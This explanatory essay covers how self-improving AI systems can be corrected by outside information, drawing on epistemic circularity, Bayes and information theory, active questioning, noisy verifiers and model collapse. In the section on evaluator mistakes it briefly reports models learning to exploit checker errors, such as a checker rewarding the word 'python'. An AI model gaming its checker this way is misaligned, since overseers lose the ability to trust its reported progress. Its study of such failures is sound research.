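# How self-improving AI systems can be corrected by information they did not produce themselves

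## What makes a correction circular

A self-improving AI system is one whose outputs help to change its later versions. It may write training data for a successor, score its own answers, rewrite the code it runs on, or do some of the research its developers use to build the next model. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, so that each improvement would speed up the next. For decades nobody could build any part of this, but parts of it are now ordinary engineering. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% dated from 2026, though their search favored recent work. They also cite the AI company Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

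Chen and colleagues define a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where "better" means better according to some evaluator. The evaluator may be a test suite, a laboratory measurement, a person or another model. A check is circular when the system and the evaluator tend to make the same mistakes, because the result then depends on the same tendencies it is meant to test. The evaluator approves the mistakes, the next version becomes more likely to repeat them, and agreement between the two can grow while accuracy stays the same or falls.

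### The parts of an improvement loop

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. It writes by drawing one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to everything it might produce. If asked many times for the capital of Australia, a weak model might answer "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. You can't tell from these percentages alone that Canberra is the right answer. Training changes the probabilities, and the question is what makes them change in a good direction.

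An improvement loop has four parts: proposals, test questions, verdicts, and a criterion that defines success. Suppose a system is trying to speed up a program that sorts lists. The proposals are the rewritten versions of the program, and the test questions are the lists on which the system tries them. The verdicts are the measured running times and a record of whether each list came out in order. The criterion is that the program takes less time and still sorts every list correctly.

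Any of the four can come from inside the system or from outside it. In this example, the system could produce every rewrite and choose every list, and a clock would still supply the running times. If the system estimated the times instead of measuring them, a wrong idea about what makes programs fast would distort both the proposals and the verdicts, and nothing in the loop would expose the error. The choice of test questions also matters, because a system that tried its rewrites only on very short lists would get true verdicts about cases that nobody cares about.

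### Why perfect self-imitation changes nothing

The barest possible loop has a model that writes text and a successor that learns to imitate the text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out where this leads. Call the first model's output distribution Q and the successor's R. The successor learns by log-loss, the usual training penalty for language models: each time an output x turns up in the training text, R pays −log R(x). The penalty is small if R gave x a high probability and large if R gave it a low one. Averaged over everything Q produces, it comes to

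Σ Q(x) · [−log R(x)]

Adding and subtracting log Q(x) inside the sum splits this into two pieces:

Σ Q(x) · [−log Q(x)] + Σ Q(x) · log [Q(x)/R(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The first piece, H(Q), is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out its outputs are. It does not contain R, so the choice of successor cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R and Q are the same, so the best successor under this rule is an exact copy of Q.

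The Australian example shows that the rule does not measure truth. A successor that copies the 70/30 split has an average loss of 0.88 bits per answer (using logarithms to base 2). A successor with the odds reversed, 70% on Canberra, has an average loss of 1.37 bits. The second successor gets the worse score even though it is more likely to name the correct capital, and further training on the same text would raise its probability of answering Sydney.

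This result is close to a tautology, and it assumes unlimited samples and perfect training. Real successors learn from finite samples, so they drift away from their predecessors. But the drift has no preferred direction, and over many generations it can destroy variety, an effect researchers call model collapse. The result still shows that any tendency to improve has to come from something other than the copying.

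One common addition is a filter, in which a checker screens the model's answers before the successor learns from them. A checker that makes the wrong decision 10% of the time keeps 90% of the Canberras and 10% of the Sydneys. Of every 100 answers, 27 Canberras and 7 Sydneys remain on average, so a successor that imitates them perfectly answers "Canberra" 79% of the time. The improvement came from the checker, since the training rule is still log-loss and the model wrote all the data. If the checker is replaced by the model's own majority vote, which keeps only its most frequent answer, the successor answers "Sydney" every time. The same vote would have made the successor perfect if the first model had favored Canberra, so a vote can help where the majority is already right. Zenil and colleagues count anything that moves the successor in a useful direction as part of the learning system, which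 seems right. They use the word grounding for corrective influence from information or constraints that the current output distribution does not determine. The checker supplied grounding in this sense, but the vote did not, because its result depends only on the model's own answers.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

Philosophers have long argued about this kind of self-checking. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The modern debate centers on an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains in detail. A driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence of that. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right on this occasion.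 She does the same on many other days, at many different readings, and finds the gauge right every time. From this record she infers that her gauge is reliable.

Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio

P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

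Roxanne tests the claim that the gauge works by checking whether its reading matches the level in the tank. Her method yields a match every time, whether or not the gauge works, because she takes the level in the tank from the gauge. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand matches would not change the odds that the gauge works.

Suppose she also has a dipstick, and comparing it with the gauge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, so a working gauge passes 90% of comparisons and a faulty one passes 10%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 9. Starting from even odds, one pass raises the probability that it works to 90%, two passes to 98.8% and three to 99.9%. A failure on the first comparison would lower it to 10%. A useful check has to fail faulty gauges more often than working ones. Being able to fail is not enough, since a check that failed half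 of all gauges at random would also have a ratio of 1.

These figures assume that each comparison goes wrong independently of the others. If instead one dipstick in ten has marks that make every comparison wrong, repeating the comparison adds nothing after the first pass. A hundred passes would leave Roxanne at 90%, and she would need a different dipstick to improve on that. A check can also be partly circular. Suppose that half the time Roxanne copies the gauge reading into her log without opening the tank. A working gauge then passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 55%, so she needs nine passes in a row to reach 99%, where three were enough before. If she copies nine times out of ten, she needs 55 passes, but the entries in her log look the same in all of these cases.

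Rereading a source can sometimes reveal that it is unreliable. If Roxanne's fuel gauge swings from full to empty while her car is parked in the garage, the gauge alone gives her evidence that it is faulty. The encyclopedia reports a similar point by Alvin Goldman about eyesight. If vision were unreliable at random, it would produce many contradictory beliefs, and people would notice. Systematic errors would not produce those contradictions. Likewise, if a language model answers the same question twenty times and its answers vary, that is a warning, but twenty identical answers could reflect either knowledge or a fixed mistake.

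### How much independence is it reasonable to ask for?

Vogel used Roxanne's case to argue that reliabilism is wrong. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. On that view, each of Roxanne's steps seems justified, because her eyesight, the gauge, deduction, and induction from a long record are all reliable. She should then be justified in believing that the gauge is reliable, which looks absurd.

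Stewart Cohen argues that this difficulty arises for any theory that allows "basic justification", meaning justified beliefs from a source that nobody has first shown to be reliable. This includes theories on which justification comes from evidence such as visual experience. But a theory that forbids basic justification runs into a regress. A person would have to verify one source with a second before trusting it, and the second with a third, and since nobody has an endless supply of sources, the chain must eventually return to a source it already includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, James van Cleve argues that forbidding basic justification leads to wide-ranging skepticism.

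Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* describes two ways reliabilists can answer. One is to accept that their theory permits Roxanne's reasoning and argue that the reasoning is less bad than it looks. Some philosophers hold, for instance, that a circular argument fails only as a way to persuade someone who doubts its conclusion. That defense doesn't fit Roxanne's case well, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge, and Roxanne simply doesn't know whether it is reliable.

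Reliabilists could instead say that Roxanne's way of reasoning is unreliable, since it would certify a broken gauge as readily as a sound one. Vogel had considered this reply and raised three objections. First, there is no principled way to choose the description under which to judge her process, such as "reading a good gauge" or "certifying a source by itself". Second, reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the skeptic, so they cannot condemn it. Third, if every step is reliable, it is hard to see how the whole process could be unreliable. Jonathan Weisberg answers the third objection by pointing to feedback. Roxanne draws intermediate conclusions about the tank from the gauge, then uses them to give the gauge more support than the readings alone gave it. Briesen answers the first by arguing that reliabilism has to solve the problem of choosing a description for every belief, including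 the belief that there is a maple tree outside the window. In answer to the second, Briesen argues that reliabilists can explain without circular reasoning how beliefs about the world are justified. They need circular reasoning only for the further claim that they are justified in believing that those beliefs are justified.

The second reply seems stronger because it identifies the same fault as the Bayesian calculation, but the debate continues. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp argue that Weisberg's ban on feedback is too broad and propose milder restrictions. In *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, Weatherson (2009) argues that another reliabilist solution, by Hilary Kornblith, makes the problem harder. A recent book chapter, *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025), still discusses whether a way of forming beliefs can certify itself.

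In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Michael Titelbaum tries to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure without first settling which theory of justification is true. He argues that it is a "no-lose investigation", meaning that she starts with no justification for the claim, knows in advance that the inquiry will give her none for denying it, and knows that if the claim is true she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum gives the example of a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumor is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester obeys, and every story is true, but the stories don't justify the king in believing the rumor because he ordered the evidence himself. Vogel had doubted that this was the defect, because a person checking whether they are conscious can also get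 only one answer. Titelbaum replies that anyone who begins that inquiry already has justification for the answer, so it is not a no-lose investigation.

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) identifies a limit to outside correction. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another person can go and look, inspect a photograph, or have an instrument read the photograph, but eventually someone has to use their eyes. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability takes some of its premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Even so, he argues, a good track record can justify trust in perception, although the record itself depends on perception, if perceptual beliefs can be justified without first proving that perception is reliable. But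 the record cannot convince someone who really doubts their senses. In later work, Alston conceded that this achieves little, because believers in crystal balls could also say that their method, if reliable, is vindicated by its own record.

Nobody can reasonably require that an AI system be checked from a standpoint outside all belief, because people have no such standpoint either. Roxanne doesn't need one to check her fuel gauge against a dipstick. She reads both with the same eyes, but her eyesight is not in question and does not make the two readings agree. The dipstick is an independent check because its reading does not depend on the gauge. Independence in this sense is relative to the claim being tested, and it comes in degrees. It is reasonable to require that a self-improving system face tests that it can fail, and that it is more likely to fail when it is wrong than when it is right.

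### What computation can add

Information theory has a general result about what a system can learn with no new evidence. Mutual information, written I(M;Y), measures in bits how much seeing Y reveals about M, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question at even odds. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D the available data, B the background knowledge, and Y whatever a system computes from D and B, including any random choices that have nothing to do with M. The data-processing inequality states that

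I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B)

Processing cannot add information about the world that was absent from the input. If a model's data contains nothing relevant to the melting point of a new alloy, no amount of its own reasoning will provide information about it, but measuring the alloy would. If the fuel gauge is initially as likely to work as not, one comparison with the dipstick provides 0.53 bits of information about whether it works, while one of Roxanne's rereadings provides none.

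It is tempting to conclude that a system shut up with its own data can never get better at anything. That does not follow, and Zenil and colleagues give a simple example of why. Take a row of 1,024 boxes, one of which holds a 1 while the rest hold 0, and let the unknown fact be the position of the 1. The complete row contains all 10 bits needed to identify the position. A searcher who has opened no boxes has none of them. After 512 boxes there is an even chance of having found the 1, which yields all 10 bits, and an even chance of having only halved the possibilities, which yields one, so the average is 5.5. For n boxes, of which the searcher has opened b, the general formula is

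log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

The row never changes, and the inequality still holds. The searcher already had the information in principle, and work has made it usable. Similarly, a large number completely determines its factors, but finding them may still take years. A model can therefore improve a good deal by thinking for longer or searching its own data better before it reaches the ceiling, and we can't tell from the inequality how far away that ceiling is.

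In both examples, though, the searcher can check whether a candidate is correct. It can tell a 1 from a 0, and it can multiply two factors and compare the product with the original number. Neither check depends on the guess that led to the candidate. Without such a test, more computation produces more candidates, but the system has to choose among them using the same judgment that needed correcting.

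### Autonomy and closure

Outside correction does not require a person. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from closure, which discussions of self-improvement often conflate. A system is autonomous to the extent that it works without human labor, and closed to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A laboratory robot may design experiments, run them and revise its theories without human help, but a failed experiment can still prove it wrong. The rules of chess determine who wins when a program plays against itself. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a mathematical argument, rejects an invalid step regardless of the model's confidence. Such systems can use almost no human-written material without becoming closed.

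A correction can be circular even when it involves people. An engineer who approves each change after reading only the system's own summary of it adds almost no information beyond what the system produced. Zenil and colleagues point out that even a large body of human-written text can have little corrective value if it repeats what the model already represents.

Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for a system that generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. An unattended robot laboratory is closed in this sense, but it is open in the sense that matters for circularity, because its measurements can contradict its hypotheses. Zenil and colleagues call this second property epistemic openness, which a system has as long as it can still be corrected in a way that is not circular. They treat it as a feature of how the whole system is built, which no percentage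 of outside data can measure. In their paper's subtitle, they claim that self-improvement is "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". They use this term for any system, including a neural one, that builds explicit hypotheses such as programs or equations and tests their consequences.

Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluators are strongest, with formal verifiers the strongest and a model's unaided assessment of itself the weakest. The literature is very young and a single annotator sorted it, but this pattern is what the argument so far would predict. Nearly all the work they survey improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. The harder case is a system that also rewrites its evaluator, as the open-ended process Good imagined probably would have to. A fixed score is enough for chess, but a system exploring unfamiliar physics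 may have to decide what to measure and what would count as a good explanation. If only the old evaluator approves the new one, the new one can inherit its blind spots. The new evaluator therefore needs to be tested on cases whose answers came from something other than the system.

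## Guessing a hidden rule with and without outside answers

Zenil and colleagues compared a closed loop with two open ones in a small experiment. They built a list of 11,250 rules, each of which generates a string of 0s and 1s. Some rules repeat a fixed block, for example, and others compute each bit from earlier bits. They chose 48 as targets, and a program had to identify each target after seeing its first eight bits. Many rules can start with the same eight bits. If the rules were divided evenly among the 256 possible openings, about 44 would fit each one.

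The program then went through 14 update cycles. In each cycle it added one bit to its evidence and revised its hypotheses to fit. The bit came from a different place in each of the three loops:

- In the closed loop, the program used its leading hypothesis to predict the next bit, then accepted its own prediction as evidence.
- In the random loop, it received the true value at a randomly chosen position that it had not yet seen.
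- In the active loop, it found the position where its leading hypotheses disagreed most and asked for the true value there.

A smaller example shows how these play out. Suppose the program has seen 0101, and four rules fit.

| Rule | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 | Bit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: repeat 01011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: repeat 010100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: repeat 010110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

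The true rule is D, but the program starts with A because it is the shortest. In the closed loop, A predicts 0 for bit 5. The program accepts this and drops B and D, which predict 1. A then predicts 1 for bit 6, which removes C. After two cycles only A is left, and it fits all six bits of accepted evidence but is wrong. In the random loop, the program might learn that bit 8 is 1, which removes only B. In the active loop, it queries bit 5, where the rules split two against two, and the answer leaves B and D. These agree about bit 6, so it queries bit 7 next, which leaves only D.

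### What the three loops achieved

Zenil and colleagues scored each loop on how well it predicted 64 more bits of the target. Random guessing would average 0.5. A target that the program never identified counts as 15 cycles.

| Loop | Accuracy | Targets identified | Mean cycles needed | Consistency with accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.538 | 2.1% (1 of 48) | 14.69 | 1.0 |
| Random | 0.990 | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 7.25 | 1.0 |
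| Active | 1.000 | 100% (48 of 48) | 5.04 | 1.0 |

All three loops had perfect consistency throughout, so consistency could not distinguish the loop that identified every target from the loop that identified only one. Counting the surviving rivals would even have been misleading, because a closed loop also eliminates rivals and so looks increasingly certain.

In the closed loop's one success, the program guessed the target from the first eight bits, before running any cycles. The mean of 14.69 cycles implies this, because it is the average of 47 failures at 15 cycles and one success at zero. The loop's failure to correct wrong guesses is expected, since a leading hypothesis that supplies its own evidence can never lose its lead. The closed-loop result is therefore better read as a demonstration of this limit than as a new finding.

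The results with outside answers are more informative. The program could not have reached an accuracy of 0.990 by memorizing the answers it was given. Even if all 14 had been among the 64 test bits, knowing those and guessing the rest would have given an accuracy of about 0.61. The random loop also came close on the six targets it failed. It must have predicted about 92% of their bits correctly for the overall accuracy to be 0.990. A random question reveals such a small difference only about one time in twelve, whereas the active loop searches for it.

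In all three loops, the experimenters supplied the list of possible rules and the criterion of matching the real sequence. The most successful loop chose its own test questions, and only the verdicts had to come from outside.

### More search with the same evidence

In a companion test, the program received no outside answers. Zenil and colleagues gave it the first 16 bits of each target and gradually widened its search to include rules with longer descriptions. One method, the uniform mixture, predicted later bits by giving equal weight to every rule that fitted the first 16. Its accuracy reached 0.748 with the widest search. A small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reached 0.544 after training on the same 16 bits.

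Accuracy rose with no new data, which the data-processing inequality allows because the 16 bits had already ruled out most of the rules. But the program had some outside help, since the experimenters had taken the targets from the list it searched. The Transformer had no such list, so the gap between 0.544 and 0.748 reflects the value of a good list as well as the value of searching it.

Zenil and colleagues favor methods that give more weight to rules with short descriptions, but one such method did worse than the uniform mixture, at 0.654. Another measure of simplicity identified the exact rule most often, for 18 of the 48 targets, compared with 8 for the uniform mixture. They conclude that the test supports searching through explicit rules but does not show that any one preference among rules is best.

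Even the best of these methods failed to identify most of the targets. When several rules fit all 16 bits, further computation cannot reveal which one produced the sequence. The active loop identified all 48 targets after seeing an average of only 13 bits, made up of the first eight and an average of five it requested. Consecutive bits are often redundant. For example, if a rule repeats a block of four bits, the fifth to sixteenth bits only repeat the first four.

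### Choosing questions that can fail

The active loop's strategy is a version of generalized binary search, which Nowak (2009) analyzes in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*. At each step, the searcher asks the question that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly. An even split yields one bit of information, a split of one against three yields 0.81 bits on average, and a question with the same answer under every hypothesis yields none. Identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no questions on average, or about 5.5 for 44 rules. The active loop's average of 5.04 could be slightly lower because the leading hypothesis can be right before the last rival is ruled out.

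People often choose much worse questions. In a 1960 experiment summarized in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might test 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" every time. These answers are true and come from outside, but they cannot expose the mistake. Only 6 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it. Klayman and Ha later showed that confirming tests can expose a hypothesis that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow, as it was here.

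Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eleven language models and found the same tendency. Models that more often tested triples they expected to fail also solved more puzzles. For models that reason at length before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category was "animal". The best of the 12 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, though newer models may well do better. A high share of confirming tests strongly predicted failure. Errors by the model answering the questions had no credible effect, but the researchers checked at most two answers per game.

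Calculating the value of a question before asking it can help. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) found that when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played a version of Battleship, 14.6% of its questions could not yield any information. Estimating each question's expected information first, much as the active loop does, almost eliminated such questions.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

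Every outside answer in the hidden-rule experiment was correct, so it was safe to drop a rule after one contradiction. Zenil and colleagues list imperfect verifiers among the conditions that still need testing, but part of the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose the evaluator gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, and each error is independent of the others. With yes-or-no answers, any wrong answer contradicts the true rule. The chance that a loop has discarded the true rule after k answers is therefore

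1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that the true rule has been eliminated is about 23% after five answers and 51% after fourteen. Once it is gone, later answers only help the program choose among wrong rules. If they contradict every rule on the list, the program can detect that something has gone wrong. But if it stops when one rule remains, it may finish with a wrong rule that fits all its evidence.

One remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This lowers the risk after five questions to 3.6%, but it takes 15 answers. Keeping every rule and adjusting its weight is usually more efficient. Following Bayes' rule, the program multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 when an answer agrees with it and by 0.05 when it does not. A wrong answer then reduces the true rule's weight by a factor of 19 relative to a rival that agreed with the answer, and one correct answer on which the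 two rules differ reverses the reduction.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that for searches through ordered lists and networks, reweighting needs about

log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

questions, plus smaller terms, where n is the number of possibilities, p is the error rate and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At an error rate of 5%, that is about 40% more questions than with perfect answers. Nowak proves a similar result for lists of rules that meet certain conditions. Both results rely on independent errors, unlike those of Roxanne's mismarked dipstick.

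Training a language model is closer to reweighting than to elimination, because each verdict changes the model's probabilities only slightly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems while inverting all the test results for randomly selected groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors, although the uncertainty allows for losses of a few points. Inverting a group reverses its effect on training, so if a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average push toward better answers shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size. At 20%, the push is in the same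 direction and 60% as strong.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes this to checkers that accept incorrect answers and reject correct ones at different rates. In its model, learning depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. As long as this difference is positive, random errors mainly slow learning.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that errors a model can learn to trigger may stall its progress or make it collapse, sometimes even when the errors are rare at first. In one controlled study they describe, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

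### When the true rule is not on the list

The other favorable condition was that the true rule was always among the candidates. A system investigating something new has no such guarantee, and if the true rule is missing, choosing its own questions can make matters worse.

Suppose the true relation is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, but the program considers only straight lines. Measurements at the two ends are the most informative for fitting a line, so the program takes measurements only there. Both give y = 1, so it chooses the flat line y = 1. This line fits every measurement but is wrong everywhere between the ends. Measurements at random points would have led the program to y = 1/3, which is still the wrong shape but has only a sixth of the average squared error.

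Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. In their simulations, the harm grew as the candidates matched the truth less closely, and it shrank when the program assumed noisier measurements. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that such a program relies on its assumptions both to choose the data and to interpret them. They got better predictions from a method that also accounts for whether the questions represent the cases that matter. According to the review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a program with the wrong assumptions can occasionally get stuck repeating nearly the same question. Random questions came second in the hidden-rule experiment, but they offer some protection when the program's assumptions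 are wrong, which the experiment ruled out.

If the answers are always correct, a program that runs out of candidate rules can tell that the true rule was not among them. A program that reweights rules instead of eliminating them loses this warning, because it never runs out of candidates. It can instead count how often the answers contradict its leading rule. If the evaluator errs 5% of the time, there is only a 0.4% chance that four or more of 14 answers will contradict a true rule. A leading rule contradicted that often is probably wrong, unless the evaluator is less reliable than the program assumes. But this warning also depends on which questions the program asks, and a program that measured only the two ends of the curve would never get it.

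## Models retrained on their own output, with and without the original data

A model trained on its predecessor's output learns from a limited number of examples, so it copies the predecessor imperfectly, and these errors alone can ruin later models. Suppose a model consists of a single number, p, the probability that a coin lands heads. In each generation the model produces 10 tosses, and its successor sets p to the share of heads among them. If the first model has p = 0.5 and happens to produce six heads, the second has p = 0.6. If the second produces seven heads, the third has p = 0.7. Nothing pulls p back toward 0.5, because each generation's tosses depend only on the current value of p.

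The quantity p(1 − p) measures how varied the tosses are. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands the same way. Call the successor's value p′. On average it equals p, and its variance (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)/10. Writing E for an average, this gives

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/10 = 0.9 · p(1 − p)

The model therefore loses a tenth of its variety per generation on average, and after 22 generations less than a tenth of the original variety remains on average. As long as the model still produces both heads and tails, p is between 0.1 and 0.9, so p(1 − p) is at least 0.09. The chance that it still produces both after 50 generations is therefore less than 1.5%. If a single round gives ten heads, the next model has p = 1 and can never produce a tail. When p is 0.9, the chance of this is 35%.

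The average of p never changes, so the chance that the coin ends up always landing heads equals the starting value of p. If the weak model that answers "Sydney" 70% of the time behaved like this coin, it would have a 70% chance of ending up answering "Sydney" every time and a 30% chance of ending up answering "Canberra" every time. It would become consistent, but its final answer would be no more likely to be right than a single answer from the original model.

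Zenil and colleagues give the general rule that if each generation learns from N examples, variety falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation, however many different outputs are possible. With a million examples per generation, it would take about 693,000 generations to halve the variety. Rare outputs disappear much sooner. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million examples, and in this model it cannot come back once it is absent.

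### One outside example per generation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, prove that what happens to the coin is typical of a broad class of statistical models called exponential families. A few averages completely determine each of these models, and for the coin the only one is the share of heads. Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, gives it the same averages as the data. The data it then generates will have those averages too, plus random error with a mean of zero.

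Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If the fortune can't go below zero or above the total money on the table, a gambler who never stops playing must end up with nothing or everything. In the same way, the averages of a retrained model wander until there is no randomness left to move them. In the simplest cases, every example is then the same. Some models keep a little more variety, because their examples only have to agree on the features that the model measures. Jangjoo and colleagues also find that models with more parameters lose variety faster.

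Adding just one example from an outside source to each generation can be enough to prevent collapse, even if the model produces a vast number of examples itself. In the coin's case, a model stuck at all heads will sooner or later receive a tail from outside, which moves p slightly below 1, and it can then produce tails again. This result appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. Foffano notes in *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the physics institute ICTP, that the models in the study differ from realistic neural networks.

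One outside example does not, however, keep the model close to the truth. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for where the parameters spend their time in the long run. If m outside examples arrive in each generation from a source q, the probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

e^(−2m · KL(q‖θ))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that appeared in the result about self-imitation. When the outside examples are tosses of a fair coin, this becomes a simple formula for p:

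density of p ∝ [p(1 − p)]^(m − 1)

With one outside toss per generation, the exponent is zero, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The model never gets stuck, but at any given moment there is a one-in-five chance that it gives one side of a fair coin a probability above 90%. With ten outside tosses per generation, p has a standard deviation of about 0.11 and is between 0.39 and 0.61 roughly two-thirds of the time.

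The formula assumes that the model makes many tosses of its own in each generation. Suppose it makes 1,000 and receives ten from outside. After 10,000 generations it has received 100,000 outside tosses, which together would be enough to estimate p to within about 0.002. The model's estimate is still typically off by 0.11, about as much as an estimate from 21 tosses. The model loses nearly all of the outside information because each generation passes on only a single number and then adds fresh noise to it.

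Jangjoo and colleagues show that a model can avoid collapse without outside data if the fitting procedure favors certain parameter values in advance, as many standard training methods do. However, a model that avoids collapse this way can still be inaccurate. For example, a procedure that favors values near 80% heads would keep a model of a fair coin near 80% heads forever. In another of their examples, where the model generates counts, a built-in preference fails to prevent collapse, but a small amount of outside data prevents it.

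### How quickly the outside share can shrink

A system that writes more and more of its own training data will get a shrinking share of it from outside. Zenil and colleagues study what this does with a model that leaves out sampling noise. Let P be the outside distribution, Q(t) the model's output distribution in generation t, and a the share of training data that comes from outside. Then

Q(t+1) = aP + (1 − a)Q(t)

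Each generation multiplies the gap between the model and P by 1 − a, where a is that generation's outside share. If a is always 10%, less than a tenth of the gap remains after 22 generations. If a changes over time, the fraction of the gap that remains is the product of the factors (1 − a) so far. This product goes to zero as long as the outside shares add up to infinity, even if the shares shrink toward zero.

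Two schedules show the difference. The outside share is 1/(t+2) in the first (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on) and 1/(t+2)² in the second (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on). Both shares approach zero as t grows.

| Generations completed | Gap left with a = 1/(t+2) | Gap left with a = 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| In the limit | 0 | 50% |

The shares in the first schedule add up to infinity, though very slowly, while those in the second add up to only about 0.64, and half of the initial error remains permanently. If the outside text always names Canberra, the model that started at 70% "Sydney" falls to 0.7% after 99 generations on the first schedule but never gets below 35% on the second.

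The first version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) claimed to prove that a system undergoes "inevitably degenerative dynamics" as the outside share goes to zero. The schedule 1/(t+2) is a counterexample, and the later version, which has two more authors, includes it and withdraws the claim. The later version also withdraws the claim that a closed loop loses at least a fixed amount of variety in every generation. That claim was too strong, since in the coin example the expected loss of p(1 − p) is 0.025 at p = 0.5, 0.009 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1.

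The later version also puts the sampling noise back in. The system is sure to reach P if the shares of outside data add up to infinity and the number of outside examples per generation grows without limit. A system could meet both conditions by training on (t+2)² examples in generation t, of which t+2 come from outside. The coin with ten outside tosses per generation meets the first condition but not the second, and it never settles on the right value. A small percentage of outside data can therefore be enough, but probably only if the number of outside examples is large.

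### Replacing the data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse famous with an experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the collection (a token is a word or part of a word) and had it generate the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a data set the same size as the original.

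"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measures performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, performance got worse, by what the paper describes as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. The decline is easier to see in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with garbled architectural history, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Repetitive text was a suspected cause, but perplexity doubled when repetition was penalized.

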